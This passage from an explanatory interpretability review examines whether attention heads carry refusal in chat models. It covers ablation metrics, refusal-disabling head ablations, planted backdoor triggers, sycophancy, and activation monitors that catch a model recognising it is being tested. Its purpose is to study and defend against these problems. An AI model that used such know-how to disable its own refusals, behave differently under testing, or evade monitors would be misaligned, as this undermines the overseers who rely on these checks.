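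Researchers would first describe the important heads in one run by what their QK circuits match and what their OV circuits write. They would then use these descriptions to find heads in the other runs, pair them one-to-one with the original heads while ignoring the attention sink, and ablate them. As a control, they would ablate random heads from the same layers. They would also repeat the matching within a single run on new text to measure labeling errors.

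If the selected heads did the same job in every run and removing them did similar damage, specialized heads would be a repeatable result of training. If the runs performed the same steps but their heads could not be matched one to one, it would make more sense to catalog the steps than the heads. It may also be that basic heads, such as those for induction, recur in every run while heads for more specific tasks do not. Results from the small models suggest this last pattern, but researchers have tested far more runs for attention patterns than for function.

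## What this means for finding safety-relevant mechanisms

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and several research groups have looked for the attention heads responsible. If a few heads are responsible for refusals, a developer could build a monitor that reads those heads while the model runs and raises an alarm when their activity looks wrong. The developer could also argue that an update did not weaken refusal because it left those heads unchanged.

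The two uses need different evidence. A monitor needs a signal that correlates with refusal, including on untested inputs. A head can provide this signal without helping to cause refusal. The safety argument needs heads that do cause refusal, and the list must include everything refusal depends on, since the update could have damaged anything left out.

### What "these heads carry refusal" has to show

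Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, propose standards for claims of this kind. A method's importance scores should match the effects of real interventions, and the components it finds should account for most of the behavior. The finding should also hold up under new random seeds and paraphrased prompts, and the explanation should help people predict what the model will do. The causal part of the claim has three measures. If $M$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, they are

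$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without the heads}}}{M_{\text{intact}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{heads alone}}}{M_{\text{intact}}}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{|s_{\text{refusal}}|}{\sum_b |s_b|}$$

where $s_b$ is how much ablating the heads changes behavior $b$, and the sum covers refusal and a set of control behaviors.

Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests, but only 18 percent after we ablate the heads. Necessity is then 72/90, or 0.8. If we instead keep the heads and replace everything else with reference values, and the model refuses 63 percent, sufficiency is 63/90, or 0.7. If the ablation also lowers the mathematics score by 6 points and the coding score by 2, specificity is 72/(72 + 6 + 2), or 0.9.

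Specificity depends heavily on the choice of controls. If the same ablation also lowers another control behavior by 40 points, such as following formatting instructions, specificity drops to 0.6. Since a head can have several functions, the controls need to include behaviors that might rely on the same heads, and two standard benchmarks probably won't cover them.

### The first search for refusal heads

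The main early study is now mostly of historical interest, because its models date from 2023. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, examined Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, which have 1,024 heads each and come from the same base model. They scored head $h$ on a harmful request $q$ by how far ablating it changes the model's prediction of the next token:

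$$\text{Ships}(q, h) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(q;\theta)\,\|\,p(q;\theta \setminus h)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ, but it does not show the direction of the change. Suppose the intact model starts its reply with a refusal 90 percent of the time and with "Sure" otherwise. A head whose removal lowers the refusal rate to 60 percent scores 0.23, and one whose removal raises it to 99.5 percent scores almost the same, 0.21. Zhou and colleagues argue that a change is likely to be a move toward compliance, because refusals are so uniform to begin with. That is reasonable, but the score still needs to be checked against what the model writes.

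They used a second version of the score for a whole set of harmful requests. They collected the final layer's residual-stream vectors for all the requests, extracted the main directions in which those vectors vary, and measured the angles between the original directions and the ones they got after ablating a head. A greedy search then built small groups of heads, adding at each step the head that turned the directions most.

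Ablating most of the 1,024 heads individually made a negligible difference to refusal, but ablating a small minority made a large one. The same heads stood out on two sets of harmful requests, and one head in Llama-2-7b-chat mattered far more than the others. Ablating groups of about three heads had the largest effect. With larger groups, the rate of harmful answers fell again, but only because the model had started to produce nonsense, which the test counts as harmless. A low rate of harmful answers therefore doesn't always mean that a model is refusing.

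Two further results make this striking concentration harder to interpret. The first is that the findings depend on the method of ablation. Zhou and colleagues either flattened a head's attention, so that it averaged over all earlier tokens equally, or shrank its output almost to zero. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the ten top-scoring heads under one method overlapped little with the ten under the other. When they chose heads for a whole dataset, flattening severely weakened refusal, while shrinking the output had almost no effect.

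Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads matter for extracting information about harm from the request, and that redundancy can hide the loss of a head's output. But a head with flattened attention still outputs a blend of every earlier token, which later layers may process as if it were real information. Li and Janson called this kind of damage spoofing. If spoofing explains the difference, the experiment shows that the heads can disrupt refusal, but not that refusal needs them. Replacing each head's output with its output on another harmful request would help separate the two explanations.

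In the second result, replacing only the chat model's attention weights with the base model's left it nearly as safe as before. So the attention heads may already have picked out the relevant information before refusal training, and the decision to refuse may have developed largely in other parts of the model. If so, "refusal heads" is a misleading name for heads that supply information for that decision.

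Ablating the heads lowered scores only slightly on five general benchmarks, which is some evidence of specificity. But the pruning experiments showed that tests with fixed answer options can miss a large drop in performance on tasks where the model has to write out its answer.

### Letting neurons into the search

A search confined to heads can only find heads, even if most of the mechanism is in the MLPs. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave each head and each neuron a switch and learned the settings by gradient descent from 100 examples. The model ran with every switch fully on or off, but the gradient calculation treated the settings as continuous so that training could adjust them. They learned two sets of switches: one defines a small circuit that should refuse harmful requests by itself, and the other defines a remainder that should keep the model's general abilities but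 not its refusals.

Yu and colleagues tried three versions of the search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Units the search could remove | Share removed | Loss of refusal | MMLU score (69.7 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and neurons | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons | Nearly complete | 64.2 |
| Neurons only | 0.32% of neurons | Nearly complete | 64.2 |
| Heads only | 8.89% of heads | Large but partial | 59.3 |

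The heads-only search removed about 91 heads. It affected refusal less than the neurons-only search did, and it reduced the model's general knowledge twice as much. In this model, heads look like a poor unit for separating refusal from everything else. None of the three searches separated refusal cleanly, since they lowered MMLU scores by 5 to 10 points.

Yu and colleagues also report that the small circuit is sufficient. With only 0.32 percent of heads and 1.38 percent of neurons still on, Llama gave no harmful answers. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model with 99 percent of its parts off may be unable to write a harmful answer. In another experiment, they dismissed a zero rate for this reason, as a sign that the model had collapsed. A better test would count recognizable refusals and check that the model does not also "refuse" harmless requests.

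Their work on backdoors avoids some of these problems because they planted the mechanism themselves. They trained models to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt, then searched for the components responsible. In one case, a trigger phrase made Llama refuse ordinary requests. Removing 0.42 percent of the neurons cut the trigger's success rate from 100 percent to zero on familiar data and 0.4 percent on new data, and lowered the school mathematics score only from 72.5 to 72.0. A subtler backdoor, which made the model misclassify text written in a poetic style, still worked 30.1 percent of the time on new data after the removal. The method can find a planted mechanism, but a behavior added in a short round of fine-tuning may be more compact than one that developed over a full training run.

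### Truthfulness and sycophancy

There is less evidence that heads specialize in truthfulness. Bar-Shalom and colleagues found heads whose attention tends to change when a model makes something up, and their detector worked on models it was not trained on. This supports using attention to monitor for fabrication, but it does not show that these heads cause it. Ahmad and colleagues did intervene on models that were judging statements true or false, but mostly on MLP neurons rather than attention heads.

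Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, lends itself to a test that Barez and colleagues describe. One runs the model on a prompt where it answers honestly, but copies in the activity of the suspected components from a prompt where it is sycophantic. The result is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{honest}}}{M_{\text{sycophantic}} - M_{\text{honest}}}$$

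With sycophancy ratings of 0.1 on the honest prompt, 0.9 on the sycophantic one and 0.3 after copying, recovery is 0.25. Those components would account for about a quarter of the difference, and a monitor or fix aimed only at them would probably miss much of the rest. The result would also need to hold for other topics and phrasings, because the heads might, for example, respond to a user's stated opinion and have nothing to do with flattery in general.

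### Screening 1,024 heads

If a researcher ablates each head of a 1,024-head model and keeps those whose effect on refusal passes a 5 percent significance threshold, an average of about 51 heads will pass by chance even if none affects refusal. Correlation between the heads' measured effects doesn't change this average.

Now suppose ten heads matter, and each has an 80 percent chance of passing the test. The researcher repeats the test on prompts not used in the first screen.

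| Stage | Heads that matter | False positives | Share that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 10 | 0 | – |
| After the first screen | 8 | 51 | 14% |
| After held-out prompts | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |

One could also use a stricter threshold from the start. Dividing 5 percent by 1,024 reduces the expected number of false positives to 0.05, but heads with modest effects will then fail the test unless it uses far more prompts.

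Retesting on held-out prompts filters out heads that passed the screen by chance, but not heads whose loss damages the model in general, because that damage will appear on any prompts. To account for it, the researcher needs to compare the selected heads with random heads from the same layers. If ablating the nine heads that passed the retest lowers refusal by 40 points, and ablating random sets of nine lowers it by 25 on average, only 15 of the 40 points depend on which heads the screen picked. Counting coherent refusals, rather than the absence of harmful text, also prevents nonsense from being scored as refusal.

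Both checks concern heads that passed the screen. Joint ablation can find some that a one-at-a-time screen misses, such as duplicates. Testing all 523,776 pairs at the same threshold isn't much help, because it would produce about 26,000 false positives. Screening the other 1,015 heads again with the nine survivors ablated takes far fewer tests. A head that matters only in this second screen may be a backup, though the screen brings another 51 false positives and needs its own held-out prompts. It will also miss duplicates unrelated to the nine. Learned switches like those in *SafeSeek* are more likely to find those, because they adjust all the heads together.

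Few searches go this far, partly because the tests take so long. Zhou and colleagues estimated that generating full answers after ablating each head of Llama-2-7b-chat would take about 850 hours on one high-end processor, compared with 6 hours for their score. A sensible compromise is to rank all heads with the faster score, then run the slower tests on the top-ranked heads and a random sample of the rest, to check for heads the score missed.

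### Should developers want refusal in a few heads?

If refusal depends on a handful of heads, researchers can find it quickly, read it easily and protect it during later training, but damaging those heads is enough to disable it. Spreading refusal over many heads makes it more robust but harder to locate, because ablating any one head has little effect. An auditor who removed heads one at a time might conclude that the model had no refusal mechanism.

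Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, tried to spread refusal across more heads. They fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the models' own responses to 256 harmful instructions, switching off each head with probability 0.5 at every step. This should push the model to learn refusal in several places, because it could not rely on any particular head. They left every head on for ordinary instructions and in the finished models.

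Afterwards, refusal declined much more slowly as the researchers removed heads. The models also resisted adversarial prompts far better. Three of them gave harmful answers at most 2 percent of the time, while the fourth, Qwen-2, still did so 21 percent of the time under one kind of attack. These are some of the measured costs, before and after training:

| Model | MMLU | Science questions (ARC) | School mathematics | Harmless requests refused |
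|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 46.4 → 45.6 | 44.2 → 41.7 | 23.0 → 21.4 | 79.1 → 81.1 |
| Llama-3 | 65.0 → 63.8 | 52.9 → 51.9 | 75.7 → 75.7 | 62.6 → 60.2 |
| Qwen | 54.2 → 53.2 | 39.6 → 39.9 | 50.3 → 49.9 | 54.3 → 54.2 |
| Qwen-2 | 69.9 → 70.0 | 51.1 → 50.1 | 73.2 → 73.0 | 14.5 → 13.3 |

The rates in the last column are so high because it uses harmless requests chosen to look harmful. Across all seven ability benchmarks and four models, 18 of the 28 scores fell, 9 rose and 1 stayed the same. The average loss was small, about a third of a point, at least on tests of this kind. Huang and colleagues can't tell whether the losses come from switching off heads or from the limited set of ordinary instructions in the training data. Switching off heads at lower rates (0.1 or 0.3) could lead to overfitting and noticeably worse general performance.

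The experiment does not settle whether refusal spread out across heads. The main comparison is with the original models, which had no extra safety training, so the same training with every head left on might have produced part of the gain. Refusal could also have become stronger everywhere without becoming more evenly distributed, and it would then survive the loss of more heads too. Comparing the top heads' share of the refusal signal before and after training would show whether refusal spread out or only became stronger.

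Huang and colleagues measured that signal with a refusal direction, the average residual stream on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. A head's score is the size of its output along this direction, ignoring the sign. If the direction is (0, 1), a head that writes (3, 4) and one that writes (3, −4) both score 4, though the second works against refusal. A ranking by this score can therefore mix heads that promote refusal with heads that suppress it.

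In Llama-2-7b-chat, Huang and colleagues found the important heads mainly in the middle and later layers, while Zhou and colleagues had found them mainly in the early layers. Both may be right, because they used different methods. Zhou and colleagues used ablation, which measures everything that follows from losing a head, so it can pick out early heads that later layers depend on. Huang and colleagues used projection, which measures only what a head writes along the refusal direction, so heads that pass on information in some other form will score low. A monitor built on one list would therefore track a different stage of the process from a monitor built on the other.

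The refusal direction also eases the trade-off between robustness and ease of monitoring. Spreading refusal over many heads makes it hard to monitor head by head, but it may still be easy to monitor in the residual stream, where the heads' outputs add up. Suppose a model refuses when the stream's component along the refusal direction exceeds 10. Three heads that write 4 each bring it to 12, and so do 60 heads that write 0.2 each. If one head fails, the component drops to 8 in the first model, which stops refusing, but only to 11.8 in the second, which still refuses. A monitor that reads the stream measures 12 in both models when they are intact.

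### What to recheck when the model changes

Fine-tuning doesn't change how heads are numbered, so a list of head indices remains a useful starting point. Zhou and colleagues found substantial overlap between the top safety heads of Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna, and Wu and colleagues had found the same for retrieval heads before and after further training. But fine-tuning can still make a model less safe. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model for ordinary helpfulness, its share of harmless responses to a set of harmful requests fell from 95.0 to 89.3 percent. Protecting the circuit they had identified kept the share at about 94.0 percent. Freezing an equal number of random components instead would show how much of that benefit depends on having found the right ones.

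After any fine-tuning, a developer who relies on such heads should repeat the ablations on held-out prompts, search again for backup heads, and remeasure the monitor's missed cases and false alarms. Self-repair makes the search for backups especially important for a safety argument, since a list of backups that was complete before fine-tuning may be incomplete afterward.

A list of head indices is useless after a model is retrained from scratch, because head numbers are arbitrary. A saved refusal direction does not carry over either, but deriving it again from the same harmful and harmless prompts takes little compute. A functional description, such as "attends from the end of the request to the words that make it harmful, and writes along the refusal direction", is the most portable of the three, but researchers still have to find the heads that fit it and confirm their role by intervening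 on them.

The direction in the residual stream seems the best thing for a monitor to track, and examining the heads can help explain what changed the activation along it. A safety argument needs the functional description, because measuring the residual stream doesn't show which components produced that activation or what else could produce it.

### Where researchers now stand

Barez and colleagues argue that behavioral tests alone cannot reliably catch failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under training or testing while pursuing other aims. But they are unsure whether current methods for interpreting a model's mechanisms can catch these failures either, and they list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk. They want researchers to report all five kinds of evidence, including unfavorable results.

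Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to fully explain a model's mechanisms. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behavior (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

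Neither change depends on whether heads are specialized, and some newer tools do not refer to heads. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a residual-stream vector in words and a second copy to rebuild the vector from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Training rewards descriptions for allowing an accurate reconstruction, not for being true, so the researchers checked these findings with independent methods. Lindsey argues that as written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's activations.
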